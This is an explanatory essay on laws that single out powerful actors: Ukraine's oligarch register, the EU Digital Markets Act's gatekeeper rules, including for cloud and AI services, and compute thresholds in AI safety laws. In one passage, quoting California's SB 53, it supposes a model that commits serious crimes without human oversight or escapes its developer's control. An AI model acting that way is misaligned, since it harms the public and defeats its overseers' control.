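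The law therefore addresses the trick Cato may have used when he held his share in a shipping company through a freedman. A sale does not help the seller if the buyer is an affiliate or lacks an "impeccable business reputation", a requirement that excludes people with uncleared criminal records, recent sanctions or large tax debts.

Even a genuine sale of the channel may not end her oligarch status. If her food company were worth €60 million and dominated its market, she would meet every criterion except wealth. The channel's value doesn't count towards the wealth threshold, but the €20 million in cash from selling it would. She would then meet the wealth criterion instead of the media one and still be an oligarch.

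The law is more lenient toward the buyer. If he has a clean record and meets three criteria only because he bought the channel, the council cannot list him. A man with €200 million who finances a different party could therefore buy it and stay off the register, even though he would then hold everything that had put the seller at risk of being listed. Without this exemption, few people rich enough to buy a channel would want one. But the exemption also allows one rich political donor to sell a channel to another without either becoming less powerful.

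If the council had already listed her, she could apply to leave the register after the sale, and the council would decide. The English wording is ambiguous, but it most naturally means that a person can leave once at least two of the four criteria no longer apply.

### Poroshenko and Akhmetov

Some of the best-known owners gave up their channels before anyone had to enter the register. Petro Poroshenko, a former president with a confectionery fortune, led one of the main opposition parties. In November 2021 he sold his two news channels to a new company whose owners included journalists. If the sale counted, he met only the criteria for political involvement and wealth, one fewer than the law required. A council headed by Volodymyr Zelensky, who had beaten him in the 2019 election, would have decided whether it counted.

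Rinat Akhmetov, Ukraine's richest man, announced in July 2022 that his media group would hand its broadcasting licences to the state. He blamed the law and said the Russian invasion had made it impossible to sell the business on market terms.

These cases are good evidence that the law frightened owners, but weaker evidence that it made the media more independent. By the time Akhmetov left, the main channels were already sharing a single wartime news broadcast coordinated by the government, so his exit removed a large private broadcaster when the state's influence over television was unusually strong. The war also makes his motives hard to judge, because he had lost his steelworks in Mariupol and most television advertising had disappeared.

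### Listing people or changing the rules for everyone

The most detailed criticism of the law came from the Venice Commission, a body of constitutional experts that advises the Council of Europe, Europe's main human rights organisation. Its *Opinion on the Law on the prevention of threats to national security* (2023), published in June, distinguished two ways of dealing with oligarchs. A personal approach restricts particular people identified by criteria such as wealth and media ownership. A systemic approach strengthens the general laws that stop people from using private wealth to take over the state. The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission releases opinions on draft laws aimed at limiting oligarch influence* (2023) lists the main fields as media, competition, party, election and tax law, along with measures against corruption and money laundering.

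Under a systemic approach, the businesswoman with the television channel would have to disclose that she owned it, and a limit on market share would stop her from buying too many others. A cap on donations would apply to her as to everyone else. Each rule would apply independently of the others, and no official would have to decide whether she was an oligarch.

Both approaches can use structural criteria. A cap on one owner's share of the television audience restricts people for what they hold, just as the register does. But the cap limits a particular kind of power, while the register gives a person a status, and the restrictions that follow may have little to do with how that person met the criteria. For example, a newspaper owner on the register cannot buy a state-owned power company.

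The Commission agreed that great private influence over politics is dangerous, but it regarded the personal approach as punitive (Ukrinform, *Venice Commission notes “punitive” nature of “deoligarchization law”*). It concluded that Ukraine should not implement the law because it was hard to reconcile with political pluralism and the rule of law, and might violate freedom of expression (Richter 2023, *Venice Commission*). It also worried about political misuse, which opposition politicians had feared from the beginning. Kira Rudyk, who led a small liberal party, told reporters that the law would let the president and his council decide who could control the media. As with the Florentine lists of magnates, whoever ran the list could use it against opponents. The American ban on bills of attainder would do little to prevent this, because it restrains legislatures, and Ukraine's parliament had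 left it to the executive to name the oligarchs.

The Commission also made a more general argument, which it called the "great paradox" of such laws. A country whose courts and officials are strong and independent enough to apply personal measures fairly doesn't need them, because it can use the systemic approach instead. Where oligarchs have captured those institutions, personal measures will either fail or depend on executive decisions that courts cannot properly review, which is dangerous in itself.

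This is a strong argument, but it leaves out countries in between. A country's judges might be able to check whether someone owns a television channel and has €70 million, but struggle with a six-year competition case against the same person that depended on how to define a market. Simple criteria are most useful to institutions of that kind. The Commission left some room for this by accepting that personal measures might be justified in an extreme case such as state capture, if they were temporary and supplemented systemic reform. Ukraine's law was due to expire after ten years, but it let the president's council, rather than a court, decide who counted as an oligarch, so it made little use of whatever independence Ukrainian judges had.

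The 2025 reform proposal went further, arguing that under Ukraine's constitution nobody can be legally restricted for being an oligarch, because being one is not an offence. It would have abolished the register and replaced the ban on donations by oligarchs with a ban on donating on someone else's behalf. The objection resembles Benjamin Constant's complaint about ostracism, and taken literally it is too broad. Working for a securities firm is not an offence either, but few people would conclude that the law must let a securities firm's employees help to run banks.

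### Ukraine's defence

Justice Minister Denys Maliuska described the opinion to journalists on 9 June 2023, four days before the Commission published it. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Venice Commission recommends Ukraine postpone anti-oligarchy law until war is over* (2023), he said the oligarchs had hoped for criticism so severe that Ukraine would abandon the law and the start of its EU membership talks would be delayed, but he insisted this had not happened. By his account, the experts had found that the law did not violate oligarchs' rights and only wanted Ukraine to wait until the war was over. According to Fornusek's *Minister* (2023), he reasoned that the invasion had already weakened the oligarchs by destroying their businesses, and that nobody could properly assess the law's effects in wartime.

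The published opinion was much less favourable. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe calls on Ukraine to suspend law on oligarchs* quotes its "strong concerns" about whether the law was compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. Maliuska had a better point about the war. If the invasion had reduced the oligarchs' power more than the register was likely to, there was less need to take the register's risks. But that is a reason to delay the law, and the Commission's main objections would apply equally in peacetime.

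### Georgia and Moldova

Georgia copied much of the Ukrainian model. Its draft law had three criteria, covering politics, broadcasting and wealth, and a person had to meet all of them. An anti-corruption bureau, instead of a security council, would have decided who met them. In its interim opinion of March 2023, the Commission saw a high risk of abuse. It thought public statements about using the law against the opposition raised that risk further, according to InterPressNews' *Venice Commission*. Many of the government's critics thought the country's real oligarch was Bidzina Ivanishvili, the billionaire founder of the ruling party.

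Georgia then removed most of the penalties from the draft. The Commission still objected, and according to the Georgian broadcaster Rustavi 2, it warned that officials could apply even the milder version arbitrarily. This suggests that reducing the penalties does not solve the problem if the people in power can still choose whom to label. Parliament passed the draft at its second reading on 13 June 2023, days after the Commission adopted its final opinion, but the bill does not seem to have become law.

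Moldova also drafted a law on the Ukrainian model, but it was more willing to change course, and in May 2023 it adopted an action plan that relied more on general rules. According to Richter, one measure would lower the share at which a broadcaster counts as dominant in forming public opinion from 35 to 25 per cent. A group with 30 per cent would then be above the limit no matter who owned it or how rich the owner was.

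### A register without names

Ukraine came fairly close to using its oligarch register. The president approved rules for it in June 2022, and the following month the council's secretary, Oleksiy Danilov, said that 86 people fell under the criteria, according to Ukrinform's *Danilov* (2022). The EU had just made Ukraine a membership candidate and asked it to implement the law in a legally sound way that took account of the coming Venice opinion. The opinion's main advice was not to implement the law, so Ukraine could not easily both implement it and take account of the opinion.

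The government had planned to open the register three months after the final opinion. Instead, in September 2023 it revised its plan against oligarchs to follow the Commission's findings, according to an Interfax-Ukraine headline. The 2025 reform proposal still treated the 2021 law as current. As of October 2026, there is no sign that parliament has repealed the law or that the council has put anyone on the register. Unless parliament acts, the law will expire in November 2031.

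The council has meanwhile used sanctions against some of the same people. In February 2025 it imposed sanctions that froze the assets of Poroshenko, Ihor Kolomoisky (another former television owner) and three other wealthy men, a far harsher penalty than anything in the oligarch law. The authorities said the sanctions responded to threats to national security, while Poroshenko called them politically motivated. Abandoning the register therefore did not remove the danger the Commission had identified, because the president's council could still impose severe restrictions on a political rival without first convincing a court.

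## Digital gatekeepers (2020–2026)

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, label large technology companies "gatekeepers" if businesses depend on them to reach customers. This power resembles that of Ukraine's council to label oligarchs, except that the act sets numerical thresholds and lets companies appeal to a court. The act imposes the same list of duties on all gatekeepers, whether or not they have broken antitrust law.

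### Why regulators stopped waiting for a case

In an ordinary European antitrust case, the Commission has to define a market, show that a company dominates it, and prove that the company abused its position. In November 2010 it began investigating whether Google favoured its own shopping service in search results. It fined Google €2.4 billion in 2017, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in September 2024, almost fourteen years after the investigation began.

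EU lawmakers wanted something faster than antitrust enforcement, which, according to the Act's preamble, comes after the event, requires a long investigation of complex facts, and may not reach a powerful platform that dominates no market in the legal sense. The preamble also warns that digital markets can "tip". A service becomes more useful as more people join it, so a large enough lead may become impossible to overcome.

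The Commission proposed the Act in December 2020. Under it, officials decide once whether a company is a gatekeeper, and the duties then apply without proof of harm in each case. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own products above rivals' products or stop businesses from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere.

### How a company becomes a gatekeeper

A gatekeeper must meet three requirements, and the Act attaches a rebuttable presumption to each:

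| Requirement | When the Commission presumes that a company meets it |
|---|---|
| A significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. The company must also offer the same service in at least three member states |
| A service that is an important gateway between businesses and users | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
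| An entrenched and durable position, now or in the near future | Both user thresholds met in each of the last three financial years |

The 45 million users are about a tenth of the EU's population. Lawmakers included market value because a company may earn little from its users today but have the money and the reach to earn much more later.

The company must also provide at least one of the ten kinds of "core platform service" listed in the Act: intermediation services such as marketplaces and app stores, search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms, messaging services, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing, and the advertising services of a company that offers any of the others. The Act would not cover a company that only made computer chips, however much of the world's supply it controlled.

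A company that meets all the thresholds must notify the Commission within two months. The Commission then has 45 working days to designate it, and the company has six months to comply. These steps take less than a year in total, but they begin only after three years above the user thresholds. A service that becomes indispensable in its first year could therefore operate for about four years before the duties apply.

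In September 2023 the Commission designated six companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft) as gatekeepers for 22 services. In April 2025 it withdrew the designation of Facebook Marketplace because the service had fewer than 10,000 business users.

The duties are conduct rules that apply only to companies above a structural threshold. The Commission may impose structural remedies, including a break-up, only if it has issued three decisions against a gatekeeper within eight years for breaking the rules and the gatekeeper has kept or strengthened its position. It may then also temporarily ban the company from making certain acquisitions.

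### ByteDance tries to prove otherwise

A company that meets the thresholds can still argue that it is not a gatekeeper. The Commission can reject its arguments without a full investigation unless they are "sufficiently substantiated" and "manifestly" call the presumptions into question. Under the preamble, officials may consider how far a service exceeds the user thresholds and how important it is compared with others of its kind, but they must ignore arguments about how to define the market or about the efficiency of the company's practices.

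ByteDance challenged its designation under these rules in court. Its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion, so it qualified through its market value. TikTok had reported about 125 million monthly users in the EU in early 2023, nearly three times the threshold. ByteDance argued that its market value came mostly from China (Al Bawaba, *TikTok loses bid to ditch EU digital gatekeeper designation*, 2024) and was therefore weak evidence of its impact in Europe. It also argued that TikTok's users were not locked in, because they also used other apps, and that TikTok was a challenger whose larger rivals had already copied its short videos.

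The General Court of the European Union ruled against ByteDance on every point in *Judgment of the General Court* (2024). It reasoned that ByteDance's high global value and large number of European users together showed that the company had the money and the potential to profit from those users. It also reasoned that users could depend on TikTok even if ByteDance had no wider group of services to lock them into. TikTok had quickly grown to half the size of Facebook and Instagram since arriving in 2018, when it may have been a challenger, and rival video services had not reversed that growth. *The DMA's Little Piece of Heaven* (Ribera Martínez, 2024) called the judgment the first to directly address the legal standards of the Digital Markets Act.

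ByteDance appealed, and The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe’s top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026) describes the hearing that May as the first gatekeeper appeal to reach the EU's highest court. According to Courthouse News, ByteDance's lawyers complained that a law aimed at entrenched companies was also catching fast-growing challengers. The Commission answered that TikTok's rapid growth was the reason to apply the law, which should stop platforms before they become too powerful to challenge. Advocate General Andrea Biondi, an adviser to the court, was due to give a non-binding opinion on 15 October 2026, with the judgment to follow.

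ByteDance's argument has some merit. TikTok took users from Meta and Google within about five years, which is evidence that those companies' positions were less secure than lawmakers feared. Restricting a successful newcomer along with the companies it challenged could also discourage later challengers. But ByteDance could fund its expansion from a huge business in China, and lawmakers added the market-value test to identify that kind of financial strength.

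Other companies have rebutted the presumptions. In September 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not important gateways, although all three met the thresholds. After longer investigations, it reached the same conclusion about Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing in February 2024, and about the social network X that October. Bing had enough users to qualify but was much smaller than Google's search engine. These cases suggest that a company can rebut the presumptions when its service is large in absolute terms but unimportant in its field. It cannot do so by promising to behave well, so the Act avoids the weakness of exemptions that reward a clean record.

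### Splitting a service

The Act forbids companies to split a service, by contract or by technical means, to avoid its thresholds. If the owner of a messaging app with 60 million monthly users in the EU divided it into two apps with 30 million each, both would fall below the threshold of 45 million, but the Commission could still designate the company. The Roman *lex Claudia*, as Livy describes it, had no similar rule to stop a senator from buying several small ships instead of a large one.

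Deciding what counts as one service is harder when no company has split anything. Apple told the Commission that Safari was three browsers, one each for iPhones, iPads and Macs, and that only the iPhone version met the thresholds. The Commission treated them as one browser because they served the same purpose. The rule against splitting also doesn't apply to companies that choose to stay small, as the French manufacturers with 49 workers did.

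### Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds

The Act lets the Commission designate a company below the thresholds if an investigation shows that it meets the three underlying requirements. The Commission can consider the company's size, how hard it is for users to switch to a rival, its access to data, and its other businesses. In April 2024 it used this power for the iPad's operating system, which had eleven times the required number of business users but narrowly missed the threshold for end users.

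Cloud computing is a more important test because the user thresholds fit it badly. A bank that runs all its systems on Amazon Web Services (AWS) may pay millions a year yet count as a single user. The EU has roughly 33 million businesses, so if each counted once, AWS could sign up every one of them and still miss the 45 million threshold.

In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into AWS and Microsoft Azure, the largest and second-largest cloud services in the EU. It announced in the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), published on 25 June, that both should be designated. Both companies were already gatekeepers for other services, which the Commission took as evidence of their impact on the EU market. It then gave these reasons for covering their clouds as well:

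- AWS and Azure had large turnovers, and their capacity and investment seemed to have far outpaced those of competitors.
- Their many customers found it costly to switch.
- They had led the market for years.
- Their AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor" when customers chose a cloud, and the two companies appeared to keep much of the extra demand that AI created.

The Commission's point about AI is plausible. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Azure, and Amazon sells Anthropic's through AWS. A company that already keeps its data on one of these clouds will find it easier to use the AI models there than to move the data elsewhere. A company may also choose its cloud to get a particular model, and will then find it expensive to leave. But the announcement contains no figures for how often this happens, and the Commission described the finding as provisional.

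Amazon objected that the Commission had overlooked the range of cloud services available to European customers. In ITPro's *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks ‘deterring European investment and innovation’*, a spokesperson added that customers had more choice and lower prices than ever. Amazon also argued that the EU's Data Act already regulated clouds. That law bans fees for switching between providers from 12 January 2027. However, TechRadar's *The EU is banning cloud switching fees* quotes OVHcloud, a French competitor, warning that the harder problem is technical. Customers still have to rebuild software designed around one provider's services. OVHcloud would gain from tighter rules on its rivals, but its point is a good answer to the claim that the Data Act is enough.

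Foo reports in *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech “gatekeeper” rules* that Microsoft complained the Commission was ignoring the growing power of Google Cloud and Google's AI model, Gemini. Google had 14 per cent of the world cloud market in early 2026, against 28 per cent for AWS and 21 per cent for Azure. Its smaller share is a reason to start with AWS and Azure, but market share may be a poor guide if AI is changing how customers choose a cloud provider. The complaint also revives the argument over market shares that the Act's numerical thresholds were supposed to avoid.

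If the Commission confirms its view, both companies will have six months to comply. They would have to help customers move their data and connect with rival services. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 10 per cent of worldwide sales, or 20 per cent for repeated breaches. But lawmakers wrote many of the duties with app stores, marketplaces and search engines in mind. For example, a ban on ranking one's own products above those of rivals does little for cloud customers who don't use rankings. The Commission therefore opened a further investigation into whether the duties suit cloud computing.

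The Commission missed its twelve-month target for finishing the investigations. On 30 November 2026, CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* cited anonymous sources who said the Commission would designate both services within weeks and impose additional conditions, which they declined to describe. In early December, TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* reported that a decision was still expected in the coming weeks. The designations therefore remained a proposal more than a year after the investigations opened.

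The cloud cases also show that companies judged without fixed numbers have difficulty predicting when the rules will apply to them. Amazon could calculate when its marketplace would reach 45 million users, but not when its cloud would become "an important gateway". The lack of fixed numbers gives the Commission discretion, much as Florence's test of public opinion let officials reach powerful families that the knighthood test missed. The Commission has less freedom than those officials, since it must show the company its evidence, consider a written reply and defend the decision in court.

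### AI assistants and ChatGPT

Designating the cloud services under the Digital Markets Act would mostly protect OpenAI and Anthropic, because they reach customers through other companies' clouds. It would not make either company a gatekeeper. The Act could apply to an AI developer's own product only if that product fell within the list of core platform services, which does not mention AI models.

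The closest entry is "virtual assistants". Lawmakers had voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa in mind, but they defined the category more broadly, as software that processes requests or questions, including written ones, and on that basis "provides access to other services" or controls connected devices. A chatbot that only writes poems would probably fall outside this definition. An assistant that books a hotel on another company's website fits much better, so an AI product can move into the category as its developer adds functions. The definition does not obviously cover a developer that only sells other software companies access to its model.

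AI features can also come under the Act as part of another service. Google's search engine is a designated service, so the duties still apply when Google presents its results as an AI-written summary. A chatbot that searches the web might itself count as a search engine.

The numerical test could be slow to cover OpenAI. Investors valued the company at $500 billion in October 2025, far above the Act's €75 billion threshold. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 11 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to October 2024, 41 million in the six months to March 2025, and 120 million in the six months to September 2025. If the Commission counted only this feature, 2025 would be the first full year above 45 million, and OpenAI could not meet the three-year test before early 2028. It would also need 10,000 business users who reach customers through the service.

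The Commission can designate a company before it has an entrenched position, if it foreseeably will have one, and may then apply only some of the duties. According to the preamble, the Commission should step in "before the market tips irreversibly". This part of the Act suits fast-growing AI services better than the numerical thresholds do, but it requires officials to predict which early leaders will last. Such predictions can be wrong. In 2007, for example, an official might well have expected MySpace to remain the leading social network.

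The EU's Digital Services Act, a separate law about illegal content and risks to the public, has a simpler threshold. The Commission can designate a platform or search engine with 45 million monthly users in the EU as "very large", even if it lacks a high market value, business users or three years at that size. Its owner must then assess and reduce the risks the service creates and pay for a yearly independent audit. These stricter duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company of the designation, so passing the threshold does not trigger them. ChatGPT's search feature was well above the threshold by September 2025, and the Commission said that autumn it was assessing whether to designate it.

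The reported figures cover only search because the Digital Services Act regulates search engines and services that store or spread their users' content. ChatGPT fits neither description well when it answers without searching the web. A designation limited to search could therefore leave out many of the conversations that make the product influential.

### Germany, Britain and the American bill

Germany and the United Kingdom also adopted laws to restrict platforms in advance, but they left more to officials' judgement. American lawmakers proposed a much harsher consequence:

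| Measure | Which companies it covers | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Section 19a of Germany's competition act (2021) | Those that the competition authority finds to be of "paramount significance for competition across markets" | The authority may ban listed practices |
| The UK's strategic market status (2024 act) | Those with worldwide turnover above £25 billion or UK turnover above £1 billion, if the regulator also finds entrenched power in a digital activity | The regulator writes duties for each company |
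| The US Ending Platform Monopolies Act (2021 bill) | Platforms with 50 million monthly users or 100,000 business users in the United States, if the owner has sales or a market value above $600 billion and businesses depend on the platform | Structural separation |

The German authority decides whether to designate a company by considering its money, data, related businesses and importance to other companies, with no numerical threshold. It has designated Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, each for five years. Appeals go straight to Germany's highest civil court, which saves a year or more. The court upheld the designations of Amazon and Apple. A designation applies to the whole company, so the authority did not have to investigate Azure separately when it designated Microsoft in September 2024. But the authority must still prohibit practices one at a time, and the company can try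 to justify them.

In Britain, a company must meet the turnover test to be designated, but the Competition and Markets Authority must also show that it has substantial and entrenched market power. In October 2025 the authority designated Google for general search, and Apple and Google for their mobile platforms. The search designation covered the AI summaries in Google's results but not the Gemini assistant, which the authority planned to keep under review. In July 2025 an inquiry by the authority had found that AWS and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of British cloud spending, and had recommended that the authority consider designating them too.

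The American bill, which Representative Pramila Jayapal introduced in June 2021, was closer to the railway commodities clause than to the European laws. It would have barred the owner of a covered platform from owning or controlling another business that used the platform to sell its products. Amazon could have run its marketplace or sold its own goods there, but not both. The ban would also have covered any other business that gave the owner a conflict of interest.

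The bill avoided the gap that had let Bethlehem Steel own both a railway and the railway's biggest customer. It defined control to include a 25 per cent stake, so a company could not have escaped the restriction by moving its second business into a sister company. It also counted digital assistants as platforms, so it might later have applied to AI products.

Supporters preferred separation to a duty of equal treatment because, as Khan argues, it removes an incentive to cheat. Opponents replied that customers like some of the combinations the bill would have banned, such as a phone that comes with its maker's own apps. The bill's test for conflicts of interest was also so broad that a company might not have known which businesses it had to sell. The House Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 21 votes to 20, but the full House never voted on it. There is therefore no modern evidence of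 how separation would affect a large platform.

### Whether designation has changed markets

Gatekeepers have changed their products since the duties began in March 2024, but their markets look much the same. iPhone users in the EU now see a list of browsers to choose from. Aloha, a small browser company, said its EU users rose by 250 per cent in the first month, and Mozilla reported that daily use of Firefox on iPhones roughly doubled in Germany and France. But both started from a very low level, and Chrome and Safari still dominate.

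A field experiment with American computer users helps explain the limited effect. Hunt Allcott and colleagues found in 2025 that requiring people to choose a search engine raised Microsoft Bing's share by only about one percentage point. When the researchers paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, a third wanted to keep using it. People who have never tried the alternative may have little reason to pick it from a list. The study did not examine the Digital Markets Act, but it suggests that requiring companies to offer a choice is less effective than it appears.

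The results for app stores are also modest. Apple had to allow rival stores on iPhones in the EU, and several opened. One, Setapp, announced that it would close in February 2026 and blamed Apple's complicated and changing terms. In April 2025, the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how app developers could direct customers to cheaper offers. A study that Apple paid for found that developers who paid lower commissions kept or raised their prices more than 90% of the time. Apple has an interest in that result, and lower commissions can help developers even if prices don't fall.

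Some businesses have lost out. Google removed features from its European search results to avoid favouring its own travel services, and says free clicks to hotels' own booking sites then fell by up to 30 per cent. Some of that traffic probably went to large booking websites, which are powerful intermediaries themselves. No one can say with much confidence how these markets would have developed without the Act, because the companies also changed their products for other reasons over the same period.

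For AI developers, the Act may matter most when they depend on a gatekeeper. In January 2026 the Commission began to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses, and whether chatbot companies may receive Google's search data. The Act was harder to apply to a dispute over WhatsApp. In 2025 Meta announced that it would bar other companies' general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's business service while keeping its own assistant in the app. WhatsApp was already a designated service, but the Act's duty to give businesses fair access covers only app stores, search engines and social networks. The Commission could try to extend that duty to messaging after another investigation, but in December 2025 it opened an ordinary antitrust case instead.

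## Training-compute and company-size thresholds in AI law (2023–2026)

The Digital Markets Act identifies powerful companies by their users, turnover and market value. Lawmakers regulating AI developers chose instead to look at the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP. California, New York and Illinois use 10^26 FLOP and add a test of the company's revenue.

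### Estimating training compute

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers use them to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, then adjust them so that the predictions improve. Each prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out the adjustments takes about four more operations. This gives the usual estimate:

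training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, was trained with more than three times the compute of the EU threshold but only about a third of the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. To reach the American threshold with the same amount of text, a developer would need to train a model with about 1.1 trillion parameters.

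One advantage of compute is that it combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) point out. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* repeats one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the formula.

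A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and their average speed. In another of the Commission's examples, training a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s and used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Each chip therefore averaged about 490 trillion operations a second, roughly half its advertised maximum. A cloud company that rents out the chips could check such an estimate without seeing the model.

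When a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula should count only those, because the rest aren't used in the arithmetic for that token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold. Counting all the parameters would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly put the model above the threshold.

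### From an executive order to four statutes

Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on the subject in summer 2023, made an early case for compute thresholds. The largest models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a high threshold would automatically exempt small developers. But they expected companies to count compute creatively, much as people split bank transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold for American banks. They doubted that compute alone would work for long.

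President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 set compute thresholds in October 2023. Developers had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and share the results of safety tests. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The order also covered data centres with a theoretical capacity of more than 10^20 operations a second, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about twelve days at full speed. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* recounts that President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

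The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it. The developer can then argue that its model is an exception, as companies can under the EU's gatekeeper presumption. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, based on factors such as their capabilities or number of business users. The developer of a designated model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

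Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the European Commission normally holds a company responsible for a model it has modified when the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which very few companies could afford.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the state's 2024 bill, asked a group of experts for advice, and on 29 September 2025 signed a milder law, SB 53. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

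Every frontier developer in California must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and publish basic facts about each new frontier model. Large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. California State Assembly staff called this a "very light-touch approach".

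New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally defined large developers by their spending instead of their revenue. JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* gives the threshold as more than $100 million in total spending on compute for frontier models. Lawmakers then replaced this test with California's revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

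Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe as going a significant step further than the other two state laws. Large developers must pay an independent auditor to check each year whether they are complying. As of October 2026, the position is as follows:

| Measure | Threshold | Main consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
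| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Presumption at 10^25 FLOP | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety plans and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same two tests | Similar to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |
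| Illinois SB 315 | The same two tests | Similar, with yearly audits | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

No federal statute yet sets a threshold of this kind. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the American advocacy group ARI, would cover any company that has trained or begun training a 10^26 model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI also claims that the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If so, developers face the uncertainty that a published threshold is meant to prevent.

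### Safety duties, not limits on power

All of these laws impose extra duties, the mildest consequence a structural rule can have, but none limits how powerful an AI developer can become. None of them prevents a company that passes 10^26 FLOP from training a model ten times larger, buying more chips, merging with a competitor or signing up every government in the world as a customer.

The fines are also modest, at least in the United States. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its yearly worldwide revenue, or $300 million for the same company.

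Lawmakers had dangers other than concentrated control in mind. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A company could therefore use its models to take over one industry after another, or help a president do something lawful but alarming, without creating a catastrophic risk under this definition.

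These laws may still help anyone who later wants to limit AI developers' power. California's summaries of internal use could show officials what the leading companies do with models they have not released, and Illinois's auditors will examine companies that outsiders currently know little about. But officials who learn from such a report that a company is becoming too powerful will need another law to act.

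### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule covers companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They object to model thresholds because they tend to become outdated and, more broadly, because many dangers do not come from a single model. A developer might guard its methods so badly that a foreign government steals them, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to stop reckless decisions. It might also own one model that acts skilfully without supervision and a weaker one that knows how to make biological weapons. Together the two could be more dangerous than either alone, even if the weaker one is far below any threshold.

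They compare AI developers to banks rather than drug companies. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug takes years to develop and stays the same after it leaves the factory. Poor management at a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, which is a reason to supervise the whole bank. AI developers likewise keep changing their products and have to defend them against new attacks.

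This approach also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. If a law requires a safety report for every new model, lawyers have to decide whether an update with extra training and better tools is new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a company report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities it has found in any of its systems, and separately whenever it makes a major decision that could add to the risks. SB 53 only partly solves this problem because it requires reports on new and "substantially modified" models but lets each large developer define that term in its own safety plan.

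The other alternative is to regulate how people use AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have required many businesses to write impact assessments for AI that affects decisions about jobs, loans and other services. They argue that a company advertising a job on social media might have needed one, since an algorithm selects who sees the advertisement. A rule that applied only to five or ten large developers would spare everyone else that paperwork.

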